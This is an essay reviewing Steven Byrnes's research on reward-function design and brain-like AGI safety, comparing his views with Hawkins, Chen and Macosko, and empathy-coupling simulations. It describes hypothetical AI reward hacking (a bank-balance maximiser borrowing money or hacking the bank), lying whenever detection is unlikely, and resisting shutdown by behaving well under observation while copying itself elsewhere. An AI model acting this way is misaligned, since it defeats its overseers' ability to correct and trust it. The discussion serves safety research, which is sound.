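If engineers copied the cortex's learning algorithm into a computer, the machine could learn almost anything. It would have no aims until somebody wrote its reward function, unless the algorithm had a built-in preference such as curiosity. With a reward function, it would be a simple brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), a machine that learns and forms its aims the way the human brain does.

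No brain-like AGI exists, but smaller programs already separate learning from reward. DeepMind's AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Byrnes points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that swapping the two rewards would turn a superhuman Reversi player into a superhuman player of a version where the aim is to lose.

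He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is on how to maximise it. This hardly matters for board games, because the rules already define winning, but no such rules exist for a machine that acts in the wider world.

### Three kinds of drive

Byrnes sorts the drives that a designer might include by whether the machine needs them to become competent and whether people have them.

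| Kind of drive | Examples | In people? | In a future AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for competence | Curiosity, attention to people and language | Yes | Yes, at least early in training |
| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, hunger, disgust, fear of spiders | Yes | Only if researchers work out how they function and developers agree to add them |
| No biological counterpart | Raising a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell, doing what a supervisor wants | No | Very likely |

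Byrnes thinks a machine needs curiosity mainly at the start, when it knows nothing and has no other reason to explore. Later the designer could probably switch the curiosity off. A machine trying to invent a better solar cell will have learned by then that new information is useful, so it will look for it anyway.

Curiosity alone wouldn't direct the machine towards people, so it may also need a drive to attend to them, like the one that seems to turn newborns towards faces. The drive would be fairly easy to write, since a program that detects human speech in recordings would be enough, even if it sometimes made mistakes.

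If these are the only drives a competent machine needs, a good researcher might be able to design them in a few attempts, although Byrnes is unsure. Compassion is much harder to design, so a company could have a highly capable machine long before anyone knew how to make it care about people.

### The bank balance

Byrnes expects programmers to invent drives without a biological counterpart because that is the obvious way to get a machine to do a job. If you asked a machine learning researcher to build an AI that makes money, the reward would almost certainly depend on a bank balance, B:

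r = B(now) − B(before)

At first this would work well. The machine might find new customers and raise the balance from $100,000 to $120,000, for a reward of 20,000. Once it understood loans, however, it could borrow $1 million and get a reward of a million that afternoon, without making the company any richer. The programmer could respond by subtracting the company's debts, D:

r = (B − D)(now) − (B − D)(before)

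Now the loan adds a million to both B and D, so the reward is zero. But the machine could still break into the bank's website and change the figure there. Each correction closes one loophole, and a more capable machine will find more loopholes than its programmer does.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Byrnes argues that programmers can't avoid the problem by asking only for legitimate solutions, because they want the machine to meet the specification in clever ways they hadn't thought of, and exploiting a loophole is one such way.

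A drive that sounds more ethical can fail in the same way. Suppose the designer punishes the machine for lying. The designer can punish only the lies that somebody detects, so the punishment is for getting caught. If the machine gains 2 units of reward from a lie, loses 10 when caught, and is caught half the time, then a lie yields 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 on average, and the machine will learn to be honest. But if it becomes so good at lying that people catch only one lie in ten, a lie yields 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, so the reward now favors lying.

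Programs have already exploited loopholes like these. Chen and Macosko describe an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game. It spun the boat endlessly in a circle to collect power-ups instead of trying to win the race, because this gave it a higher score. They compare this to people eating refined sugar, which satisfies a drive that evolved to make them seek nourishing food.

A reward function can also stop working because the world changes. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants grow earlier, but the caribou still migrate at the same time and miss the best of the food.

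The boat did no harm, and anyone watching could see what had gone wrong. Programmers usually deal with such failures by turning the program off, changing the reward and retraining it. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* argues that this will work until a machine is good enough at planning to treat its programmers as an obstacle. The bank-balance machine would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since its balance might then stop growing. It might behave well under observation while copying itself to another computer.

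The strength of that reason depends on how much the machine values the future. Suppose it expects a reward of 10 every day for as long as it runs. With the discount γ, those rewards add up to 10/(1 − γ), which is 20 if γ is 0.5 but 1,000 if γ is 0.99. Byrnes therefore thinks the danger comes mainly from preferences about the distant future. He doubts that designers will leave such preferences out, because one without them would achieve little and lose out to a competitor's machine.

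The boat example is good evidence that learners find loopholes. It doesn't show whether a more capable machine would resist correction, because the boat's controller had no model of its programmers.

### Hawkins's harmless cortex

Hawkins describes the brain in much the same way as Byrnes but sees little danger in copying it. In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that the neocortex only builds a model of the world, that this model has no goals or values, and that the dangerous motives come from the "old brain" beneath the neocortex. He concludes that a machine with a neocortex but no old brain would not want to take over the world.

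Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone would have no aims, but he replies that nobody plans to build one, because it wouldn't do anything useful. Designers will have to connect the cortex to some source of motivation, and the machine's safety will depend largely on which one they choose.

Hawkins could answer that a model of the world is useful for some purposes even if it never acts. People could ask it questions and supply the aims themselves, much as they use an encyclopedia. But customers also want machines that can run a project on their own. Byrnes imagines a company selling unlimited copies of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos for a dollar an hour. Buyers would expect those copies to work without someone choosing every step for them.

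Hawkins's view also has trouble explaining human ideals. He hopes that people will side with the new brain against the old one, but if the new brain has no goals, the hope for a better future can't come from it. Byrnes suspects that Hawkins has attributed the motives people are proud of, such as scientific curiosity, to the cortex, and the motives they wish they didn't have to the brainstem.

### Intelligence without social drives

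Byrnes thinks a sufficiently intelligent machine is very unlikely to become kind unless its designer gives it a special drive. This is partly because he has known a couple of people he describes as high-functioning sociopaths, who understood science and other people and carried out elaborate plans successfully. He also mentions autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. All these people have general intelligence, he argues, but their social drives differ from the usual ones and from each other's. He concludes that social drives are probably not essential for intelligence.

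One person who lacks compassion but can run a company would be enough to show that running a company doesn't require compassion. So for this part of the claim, it isn't a serious problem that Byrnes relies on a few acquaintances, provided he has judged them correctly.

But a person can lack compassion and still have other social drives. Byrnes says that sociopaths are more interested in manipulating people than toys. He thinks everyone has roughly the same social circuits, set to different strengths.

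Autism fits the argument less well. Autistic people differ greatly from one another, and someone who finds it hard to read other people's feelings may still care a great deal about those people. The abilities of autistic people suggest that a person can be intelligent without the usual pattern of social attention, which is different from lacking concern for others. Byrnes also guesses that people with typical social instincts are slightly underrepresented among the most brilliant scientists, but gives no data.

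Everyone on Byrnes's list also grew up among other people and learned from them. A child with no interest in voices might never have learned to speak. Byrnes partly allows for this by counting attention to people among the drives needed for competence. His evidence makes it quite believable that a machine could be brilliant and indifferent to human welfare, but it doesn't show that a machine could become competent without any social drives.

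Teaching such a machine to be kind might not work either. Byrnes cites Jon Ronson's *The Psychopath Test*, which reports that attempts to teach psychopaths empathy only made them better at faking it. This is one story from a popular book, but a designer who rewarded a machine for seeming kind could easily get the same result.

### Writing "be helpful" as code

The bank-balance drive is easy to write because the program can read the balance from an account. A designer who wants the machine to be helpful has no such number. The machine will probably learn what helping is, but its designer can't specify in advance which of its millions of learned patterns will represent it, just as the genome can't for a brain.

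One advantage the designer has over the genome is the ability to look inside the machine after it has learned. Engineers can copy every number in an artificial network at any moment, whereas neuroscientists can record from only a small fraction of a brain's cells.

The designer could also have people label thousands of scenes as helpful or unhelpful, then train a detector on the network's activity as it processes them. The detector would be much like a thought assessor, but its teaching signal would be human judgement instead of an innate reaction.

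A detector trained to recognize helping might learn to respond to gratitude instead, because people who get help usually say thank you. The designer could correct this by adding training scenes in which someone helps a stranger who never finds out. But this only fixes the confusions the designer has noticed, and a machine rewarded by the detector would have a strong incentive to find the others.

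Language is another advantage, because the designer could tell the machine to be helpful and, once it had learned English, it would understand. But an instruction changes the machine's goals only if its reward depends in some way on following it. The bank-balance machine would understand the instruction equally well, and might use it to work out how to appear helpful.

Finally, the designer can start again with a different reward function, while evolution needs many generations to change one. Byrnes warns that the result of each attempt may not last, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning after it left the laboratory. He compares the AGI to a child who grows up, moves to a distant city, and finds habits and beliefs that suit them better than their parents' did. He recommends that designers mostly forget about the machine's "childhood" and concentrate on its reward function.

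The order of an animal's experiences can have a lasting effect on what it values. A machine might similarly keep an early value for a long time by avoiding experiences that would change it. Good early experiences could therefore matter, but relying on them would be risky.

### Finding the right concept inside the network

Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network mean. If they succeeded with a brain-like AGI, the designer could wait until it had learned what helping is, find that concept, and connect the reward to it. Byrnes supports this research as one part of a plan, but *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives four reasons not to depend on it:

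1. Some of what the machine knows may be impossible to describe, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming.
2. If understanding one pattern takes careful study, nobody will have time to study millions.
3. The machine will keep learning, so its concepts and desires will change after the researchers have examined them.
4. A company that keeps pausing its machine for inspection will lose to a careless one that doesn't.

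To specify a value, the designer needs to find only a few concepts in the machine, such as deception or harm, and can leave most of its skills unexplained. Similarly, an observer might never work out why a car salesperson is so persuasive but could still discover that the salesperson knows the car is faulty.

Other AI systems could do much of the searching. At one minute per pattern, one person would need about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight working years, to label a million patterns, but a thousand copies of a program working at the same speed could finish in about 17 hours. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than time. A program that mislabelled one pattern in a thousand would get 1,000 wrong, possibly including the pattern for deception.

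Researchers could also study a copy while the original keeps running, and examine only what has changed since the last copy. This would reduce both the problem of continual learning and the drawbacks of pausing, but it would not help if the machine changed faster than they could analyse it. To deal with careless competitors, a law could require all companies to carry out the same checks.

Interpretability might help the designer locate the machine's concept of helping, but the designer would still have to specify how the reward depends on it. If the machine got a reward whenever the concept was active, it could earn reward just by imagining that it was helping people. The reward would have to depend on what the machine expected its plans to achieve, and on whether they did achieve it.

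### Systems that learn from human text

Large language models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make them more helpful and better at tasks. Byrnes thinks their abilities come overwhelmingly from the first stage, in which the model learns to produce what it has observed. A model can pick up common sense about instructions this way without anyone defining it in a reward function. If you ask a coding assistant to remove the memory leaks from a file, it will usually repair the code, although deleting all of it would also remove the leaks. Byrnes admits a model might sometimes delete the code, but he thinks brain-like AGI would have much less of this protection because it would learn mainly from its own rewards.

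One reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* replied that reinforcement learning does more of the work than Byrnes allows. In this reader's view, the first stage gives a model many possible ways to behave, and the second selects among them. Developers sometimes write a document that describes how the model should behave, and use another language model to judge its answers. The reward is then

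r = J(document, answer)

where J is the judge's score. Here the designer really can write "be helpful" in the reward function, in plain English, because the judge has already learned from human text what the words mean. This removes much of the difficulty of pointing to a learned concept. But the model gets its reward for whatever the judge approves of, so the problem with lying returns whenever it can fool the judge.

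Chen and Macosko think the design of current AI systems lacks something brains have, a large set of drives that hold each other in check. They suggest that this gap may be why AI is difficult to align. Developers build a powerful learner first and add its values afterwards, often by training it on people's preferences between answers. Chen and Macosko note that this training often lowers a model's scores on some benchmarks, even as people find the model safer and more useful.

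The benchmark result is weak support for this, because a model trained to give helpful answers will become somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Having many drives doesn't guarantee balance either. People have the full set of human drives and still eat too much sugar, as Chen and Macosko's own example shows. More drives would help only if they opposed each other in the situations where one of them went wrong.

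Marblestone also thinks AI researchers have neglected training signals. He writes in Asterisk that they have largely mastered network design and learning rules but have hardly explored what to train networks for. Byrnes is less satisfied with the learning rules because he thinks the cortex uses a better algorithm that nobody has discovered. Marblestone concedes that if language models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's account of the brain would have little relevance to AI safety.

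### Will language models be enough?

In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) repeats his view that the learning algorithm centred on the cortex is different from language models and more powerful. In the previous year's edition, he says that somebody will eventually copy or reinvent this algorithm. He guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says it could arrive outside that range.

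One of his arguments compares how people and self-driving cars learn to drive. A person needs little instruction and perhaps a week of practice, while self-driving cars, he says, took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Readers objected that the person has already spent years moving around and watching traffic, and that engineers have spent a century adapting roads to human drivers. These objections make the comparison much less impressive, though they don't account for the whole difference.

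Byrnes's more technical argument concerns learning on the job. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines training a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed. The model then reads several textbooks on the subject while its weights stay fixed. He predicts that it could not answer difficult questions that went beyond the books.

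A language model produces each token (a word or part of one) by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, each of which can build only on those before it. Linear algebra also has to be learned in steps, since you can't understand eigenvectors before you understand matrices. Byrnes thinks the subject needs more steps than the model has layers. A student can learn it because her brain changes as she reads, so ideas she found hard last week become easy.

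Others replied that the model can write notes to itself. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens of notes, it could in principle take a million steps in a row. But after every 100 steps it has to choose a single token, and most of what it has worked out can reach the early layers for the next token only through that choice. Byrnes answered that the notes are just a longer textbook, which the model must still understand from the beginning each time. His critics thought reinforcement learning could teach a model to write notes that it can absorb quickly.

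*Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that a long input text and a good memory can replace changes to the model's connections for most practical purposes. Developers can also change the connections. One reader pointed to a method from the company Sakana in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces the adjustments. Byrnes doesn't think this counts as continual learning in his sense.

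Results from later in 2026 favour his critics. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9% when the setup preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. In this test, an AI explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without instructions. The large improvement is what we would expect if the argument about memory is right, at least for tasks of this length.

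VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes how, in November, AI helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Byrnes had earlier supported his argument by saying mathematicians agreed that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. Even if that is still true, it has limited them much less than he suggested. He could reply that people still provide the direction, and VentureBeat does report that human researchers set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

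Whether any of this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said in September that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither gave a test for it, but Byrnes has suggested a demanding one, in which a system must found a company and build it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. Proving a theorem or solving a set of short puzzles can't show whether a system would pass.

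Even if language models reach AGI first, part of Byrnes's warning could still apply to them. His argument about the bank balance depends on how much a system learns from reward, not on whether it resembles a cortex. Developers might teach a language model to run a company by rewarding it for profit over many months. The model would start with much human common sense, but the longer that training went on, the more they would need to worry about loopholes in the definition of profit.

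## Copying human social drives into a machine

A designer who can't write a safe reward function from scratch could start from the one that human drives provide. Those drives sometimes produce people who are kind and honest even when nobody is checking, so a machine with similar drives might turn out that way too.

Sarma and Hay (2016) proposed an early version of this idea in *Mammalian Value Systems*. They divided human values into three parts: emotions that all mammals share, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. For the emotions, they used a list by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven of seven systems deep in the mammalian brain: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

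Sarma and Hay wanted their machine to learn what people value by watching them. The seven systems would supply its first guess, rather than fixed goals written down by programmers. A good first guess matters because a machine can do harm while it is still learning. They imagine a household robot that knows the family dog is nutritious but not that the family loves it. Suppose the robot starts out 10% sure that the dog is a companion, and each friendly scene it watches is three times as likely if that is true. It needs five such scenes to become more than 95% sure, but only one if it starts out 90% sure.

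The proposal is unclear about whether the machine would only know about mammalian emotions or also have them. The difference matters a lot for rage, because a household robot should understand an angry person but has no need to get angry itself.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes working out the brain's reward functions, building the useful ones into AI and leaving out those behind aggression and power-seeking. Marblestone and Zador are among the co-authors, and the paper recommends Byrnes's work as a synthesis of similar ideas. It also argues that a machine told to make paperclips would probably stop before turning the whole world into them if its drives worked like hunger, because each further paperclip would bring less reward. That is plausible for paperclips, but a satisfied machine might still do drastic things to make sure it stayed satisfied.

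### Why sympathy needs a counterweight

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) imagines that a research group has already built a brain-like AGI that pursues its reward with no concern for people. Other groups are at most a year or two behind, and the programmers ask Byrnes what reward function to write instead.

Byrnes would copy two of the four social rewards in his theory, Sympathy Reward for a friend's happiness and Approval Reward for a friend's good opinion, and leave out the two that apply to enemies. The designer would do this by keeping the friend-or-enemy signal f positive in the formula r = a × f × p. Byrnes isn't worried that such a machine would fail to stand up to bullies, because it could oppose them out of sympathy for their victims.

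A machine that had never felt spite might not recognise it in people, though, if it reads their feelings through its own, as Byrnes thinks the brain does. He suggests that designers may have to include a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or find another way for the machine to recognise feelings.

Giving a machine sympathy alone would be dangerous. Suppose an ordinary day gives a person 2 units of pleasure and a day on a heroin drip gives 10. A machine rewarded only for people's pleasure would put everyone on the drip, even if they objected. It might even kill everyone and fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

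Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent this, since most people would be horrified by a machine that drugged them. But a reward based only on their actual reactions would not be enough. If the machine loses 15 units of reward once because a person is horrified, then gains 8 extra units a day from the drip, it has gained more than it lost after two days. By then the person may even be grateful. Approval therefore has to affect the machine earlier, while it is still considering the plan. People often reject a plan because they would be ashamed to be the kind of person who would do it. Byrnes thinks this concern for self-image grows out of Approval Reward, and he wants the machine to develop it too.

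A wish for approval can also lead a machine to flatter people or seek control over them. If it wants people to like its answers now, it will tell them what they want to hear. If it wants them to be pleased in the long run, it has a reason to take control and change what pleases them. Byrnes gives the example of asking a machine for a plan to make AI safe. A convincing plan would win approval whether or not it worked, and experts disagree so much about such plans that some of them must already find bad ones convincing.

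### Finding feelings inside the machine

Byrnes's proposal needs three ingredients. The machine must have concepts of human feelings that the programmers' code can locate, it must use those concepts when it deals with people, and the concepts must then produce reward. He considers three ways to get the first ingredient:

- The programmers could copy the brain. The machine would have human-like emotions of its own, and something like thought assessors would learn to find its concepts of them.
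- They could let the machine watch a great deal of video until it had learned to predict people's emotions, then search its network for the relevant concepts and label them.
- They could write the concepts by hand.

Byrnes suspects that writing social drives by hand makes no sense, because listing the emotions is the easy part. The machine also has to learn from experience what each emotion looks and sounds like and what tends to cause it. Copying the brain would require a detailed account of how human emotions work, which nobody has and which would help with the other methods too. For now he leans towards searching the network, although this has all the usual difficulties of interpretability.

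The designer also has to decide whether the machine's reactions should keep changing after the programmers set them up. Suppose a program uses people's faces to label scenes as happy or unhappy, and the machine learns from these labels which situations to like. Later, somebody invents an implant that makes people smile whatever they feel. If the machine is still learning from the labels, it will come to like the implant.

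The programmers could stop the updates before that happens. But the machine will keep learning about the world, and might eventually think about people mainly in terms of their brain activity. Its old reactions would still be tied to its concepts of faces and voices, which might no longer affect its decisions much. A reaction that once protected people could therefore gradually lose its effect.

Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" and says he repeatedly failed to resolve it because both options seemed unacceptable. He now regards it as an unavoidable problem that people face too. If he had to choose, he would mostly let the updates continue, as they do in humans. He would also put off part of the problem by having the machine give advice about new technologies before anyone built them. This would help only partly, since a machine might change its concepts a great deal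 just by thinking about philosophy. The comparison with people also offers limited reassurance, because no single person whose reactions go wrong has as much power as the machine he imagines.

### Whom the machine cares about

Byrnes could think of only one method for the second ingredient, again copying the brain. Detectors for human faces and voices would signal when the machine was dealing with a person and make it attend to that person's feelings. Ordinary machine learning can already supply most of these detectors. He would probably also give the machine a small reward for paying attention to people at all.

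The first of his three main worries is that the machine could care about the wrong things. It might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria. Or it might care so much about the welfare of teddy bears that it gave them resources people needed.

The human example is fairly encouraging at the extremes. People's innate detectors are crude, yet they reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria. Between those extremes, people vary a lot. Some care about flies, while others think of bees as little machines and only start to care about them after reading a blog post or seeing their friends care. Byrnes speculates that before about 1300 BC, realistic statues in the Near East seemed alive to adults, which would explain why people fed them, dressed them and took them to visit other statues.

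Sympathy can itself shrink the circle of people a learner cares about. Suppose watching a friend suffer gives a learner a reward of −5. The learner could avoid this by helping, but it may be much easier to stop paying attention or stop seeing the friend as someone who matters. Byrnes thinks people withdraw in these ways all the time without noticing. A better face detector would not solve the problem, and neither would a reward of 1 for attending to people, because the penalty of 5 would outweigh it.

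He would also tune the detectors to people and not to animals, and let the machine treat animals well because people want it to. He adds that people mostly want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. A machine built this way could therefore treat animals about as badly as people do now whenever treating them well required a sacrifice.

### Turning feelings into reward

The third ingredient is the reward itself, and Byrnes again sees no alternative to following the human pattern. Watching videos could train Sympathy Reward, because the machine would see people being happy or miserable, but not Approval Reward, because nobody in the videos would be thinking about the machine. People would have to talk to it to train Approval Reward, for example by setting it a problem and saying "great!" when it found the answer.

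Designers could use a program that recognises particular people on video to make the machine care most about those people's approval. Parents have no such control over which friends their teenagers look up to. However, the program would not control how the machine tried to win that approval. Conversation is also slow, so a machine that thought a hundred times faster than a person would get very little of it compared with everything else it learned from.

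Several researchers have built much simpler versions of this last step. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an early one. An agent estimates how good its situation would be if it swapped places with another agent, and combines this with the value of its actual situation. In two small grid worlds, the method showed some potential to reduce harm to others. But the agent judged the other's situation by its own standards, so it could easily go wrong if the other wanted something different.

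Yoshida and Man (2025) based the simulation in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* on experiments in which monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, can eat food or pass it to a partner that can't reach any. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step unless the agent is fed. The possessor's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, and it gets reward for reducing its drive. Passing food doesn't affect the possessor's own energy, so it should always eat.

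Yoshida and Man tried two changes. In one, the possessor could see the partner's energy. In the other, they added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

When the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low, their combined drive is 0.05 + 1.50 = 1.55. If the possessor passes the food and its own energy stays high, the combined drive falls to about 0.08. Agents whose drive was coupled to the partner's in this way learned to share, while agents that could only see the partner's energy hardly ever did. Agents with both the coupling and the ability to see the partner's energy shared most precisely, because those with coupling alone could not see when the partner was hungry and kept passing food as a precaution.

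The same pattern appeared in a five-position corridor, where the possessor had to fetch and carry the food, and on a small two-dimensional field, where an accident could leave either agent unable to move until the other fed it.

In a further experiment, the possessor could no longer read the partner's energy directly. It saw only an "expression" of five numbers, which a fixed network calculated from the partner's energy. An identical network produced the possessor's own expressions, so the possessor could learn how they matched its own energy and use that to infer its partner's. The table shows the average number of steps the pair survived in the corridor over 20 runs.

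| What the possessor does with the partner's expression | After learning to read it | With an untrained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the partner's inferred energy | 342 | 295 |
| Adds the partner's inferred drive to its own | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Does both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

This is a small-scale version of the first method on Byrnes's list, in which a machine understands other people's feelings through its own. It worked partly because both agents expressed themselves in exactly the same way, which a machine and a person would not. Yoshida and Man were surprised that the pair survived so long even with an untrained reader. The untrained reader's output may have varied enough with the partner's energy to be of some use.

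*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) repeated the main result with a program simple enough to inspect completely. The coupling strength λ determines how much the partner's distress adds to the agent's own. In a single choice between eating and passing food, the agent switched from eating to passing when λ reached about 0.91. Without coupling, the agent ended with an energy of 0.79 and the partner with 0.19. With λ at 0.95, they ended with 0.54 and 0.44, so the agent had less energy when it helped.

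In a corridor task, the coupled agent fetched food, carried it past a hazard and handed it to its partner at the ninth step. It stopped helping when Sanyal disconnected the coupling or gave it a false reading of the partner's energy. When staying alive used little energy, a λ of 0.25 was enough to produce help. When it used a medium or high amount, the agent didn't save the partner in time at any λ Sanyal tried.

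*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) reads too much into Yoshida and Man's experiments when it cites them as support for the idea that care arises when an agent's self-regulation extends to others. Nothing in the agents' reward referred to the partner until the experimenters put it there, so it is unsurprising that observation alone changed nothing. The result doesn't show that observation could never lead to help in a richer system, a caveat Sanyal also makes about his own program. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes that observation can lead to help, because simulating other people in enough detail already brings a weak wish to give them what they want. These experiments barely test that, since the agents saw one or a few numbers and had no person to simulate.

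The agents also had no way to cheat, because only food could lower their reading of the partner's distress in these worlds. A coupled agent gains whenever that reading falls, so a more capable one might sedate the partner or interfere with the reading. The largest of Yoshida and Man's networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each, and Sanyal's program had no trained network.

In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to estimate the strength of a social drive from human data. They used an existing brain-imaging study in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes on behalf of a partner as well, and rated their happiness during the task. Mehta and Shah measured guilt as the extra drop in happiness after a partner's loss when the participant had made the choice. They used the resulting value, 1.118, to penalise two small artificial agents whenever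 a gamble left the partner worse off than expected.

These agents chose the safe option 46% of the time, close to the human figure of 48%. The figure was 40% with a penalty of 1, 15% with a penalty of 0.5, and 10% with no penalty. But the match could easily be luck. The standard error of the guilt estimate was 7.39, so the data are compatible with a strongly negative value or one more than ten times the estimate (p = 0.44). The estimate is also in happiness points per bad outcome, while the penalty applies to units of lost payment, and there is no obvious reason why one number should suit both. Mehta and Shah trained each kind of agent only once and did not use the brain images.

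### Behaving well when nobody can check

Byrnes's second worry is that good conduct may depend on the risk of being caught. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he argues both sides, as a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed, but he imagines this only because discovery is possible. A machine far more capable than people could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, and then it would not be deterred by imagining discovery.

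The optimist replies that Byrnes has misread his own motive. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with someone in public, even if they will think less of him, as long as he is sure he is right. So he seems to care more about being honest and correct than about what people think. People also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they can brainwash into liking them.

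A small change to the earlier example, in which a lie gains the machine 2 units and costs it 10 if someone catches it, shows what is at stake. If pride adds a cost c to every lie, the average reward is

2 − 10q − c

where q is the chance of being caught. With c at 3, lying is a bad idea even when q is zero. But if c slowly fell to 1 because nobody ever caught the machine, an undetectable lie would gain it 1 unit.

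The pessimist thinks that pride does fade like this. People tend to start behaving irrationally or badly when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others, which suggests that pride needs occasional real disapproval to maintain it. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, especially as Byrnes admits that Lee's power was never absolute. The optimist also hopes that the need for real disapproval depends on some setting that engineers could change. The pessimist answers that this need follows from the updating dilemma, because reactions that are no longer updated by real events eventually lose their meaning.

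Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the machine acquires them in the right way. The pessimist's worry that they won't survive seems better supported, since the closest human comparison is people with unchecked power, many of whom have behaved terribly.

### Long-range goals and virtues

Even a machine with real virtues might have a long-range goal that slowly overcomes them. AI safety researchers call a related problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". If a rule blocks the plan a machine prefers, the machine looks for the most similar plan that the rule doesn't cover. Suppose a machine wants everyone to be in constant bliss but also wants to respect social norms. It could follow today's norms while changing them a little each year, until people no longer objected to being kept in constant bliss.

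Byrnes's optimist says this assumes that the machine's virtuous side is short-sighted. A machine that respected people would notice that it was steadily changing their culture, and would disapprove. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single machine could plan ahead to protect what it valued.

The pessimist accuses the optimist of inconsistency for calling virtues safe because they do not aim at distant outcomes, then relying on them to protect the distant future. The optimist suggests that a person's idea of their own life can include both, since someone can take pride in treating people well now and in helping to bring about a good future. The pessimist replies that the two will sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees which will take priority.

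The optimist then argues that some intermediate strength of sympathy must influence the machine without overriding its other motives, since extremely strong sympathy leads to forced bliss and extremely weak sympathy does nothing. Byrnes admits that this argument isn't conclusive. Behaviour may switch abruptly instead of changing gradually, as it did in Sanyal's single choice when λ passed 0.91. The right strength also depends on the situation, since 0.25 was enough in Sanyal's corridor. A designer might therefore find a good balance in the laboratory and lose it when the machine's circumstances change.

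Byrnes thinks his pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, but still thinks it could make the plan fail. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that designers may not need to copy human drives. A machine's virtues could be quite alien, as long as it behaved safely whenever it actually had a chance to go rogue. This target is less demanding, but the essay concedes that it also leaves some worries about the nearest unblocked strategy unresolved.

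### Two routes to pride in honesty

Pride can restrain the machine only if it is pride in the right things. Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, people Bob admires think highly of wine connoisseurs. He enjoys their approval when he talks about wine, and later enjoys just imagining it. On the "desire-first" route, Bob simply loves wine. He comes to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then feels proud to be the sort of person they would admire.

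The person-first route seems unlikely to make a machine honest. Suppose its designers make it want the approval of a man called Hugh, who values honesty. Hugh will approve of some answers that are honest and some that only seem honest. He shows approval every time the machine earns a reward, so his approval is what the machine will most easily learn to pursue. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because it directly affects how Hugh reacts. The designers could try to stop the learning while the machine was still honest, but Byrnes doubts that honesty would come first.

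Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. The designers would make confusion unpleasant for the machine and understanding delightful. The machine would then admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty and his urge to tell people what he has worked out in the same way. He would ask such a machine to study the dangers of more powerful AI and tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it.

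Any capable machine will want to avoid being confused, because confusion gets in the way of almost every goal, but it could understand everything perfectly and still lie to everyone else. This route therefore also has to explain why the machine would be honest with others. Byrnes explains this partly by admiration and partly by what he calls "internal cross-talk", in which a person's delight in an idea spills over into their thoughts about how others will receive it. He once attributed this spillover to a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes. A clever machine would soon correct that mistake, so he now hopes the spillover does not depend on any belief, though he is still unsure how it works.

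His evidence is mostly his own personality and those of some colleagues. He acknowledges that part of the approach's appeal is its familiarity, and that nobody starting from scratch would design such a roundabout way to make a machine honest. The approach also conflicts a little with his preferred way of supplying the first ingredient. He doesn't know whether the desire-first route requires the machine to have human-like feelings. If it does, finding and labelling concepts of other people's feelings may not be enough.

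Even if the machine were honest, people might ignore its warnings. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but thinks the others he knows of are worse.

### What brain mapping would have to find

To copy human social drives, researchers would first have to find the cells that signal another person's presence, the inputs that carry information about how that person feels, and the route from these cells to reward.

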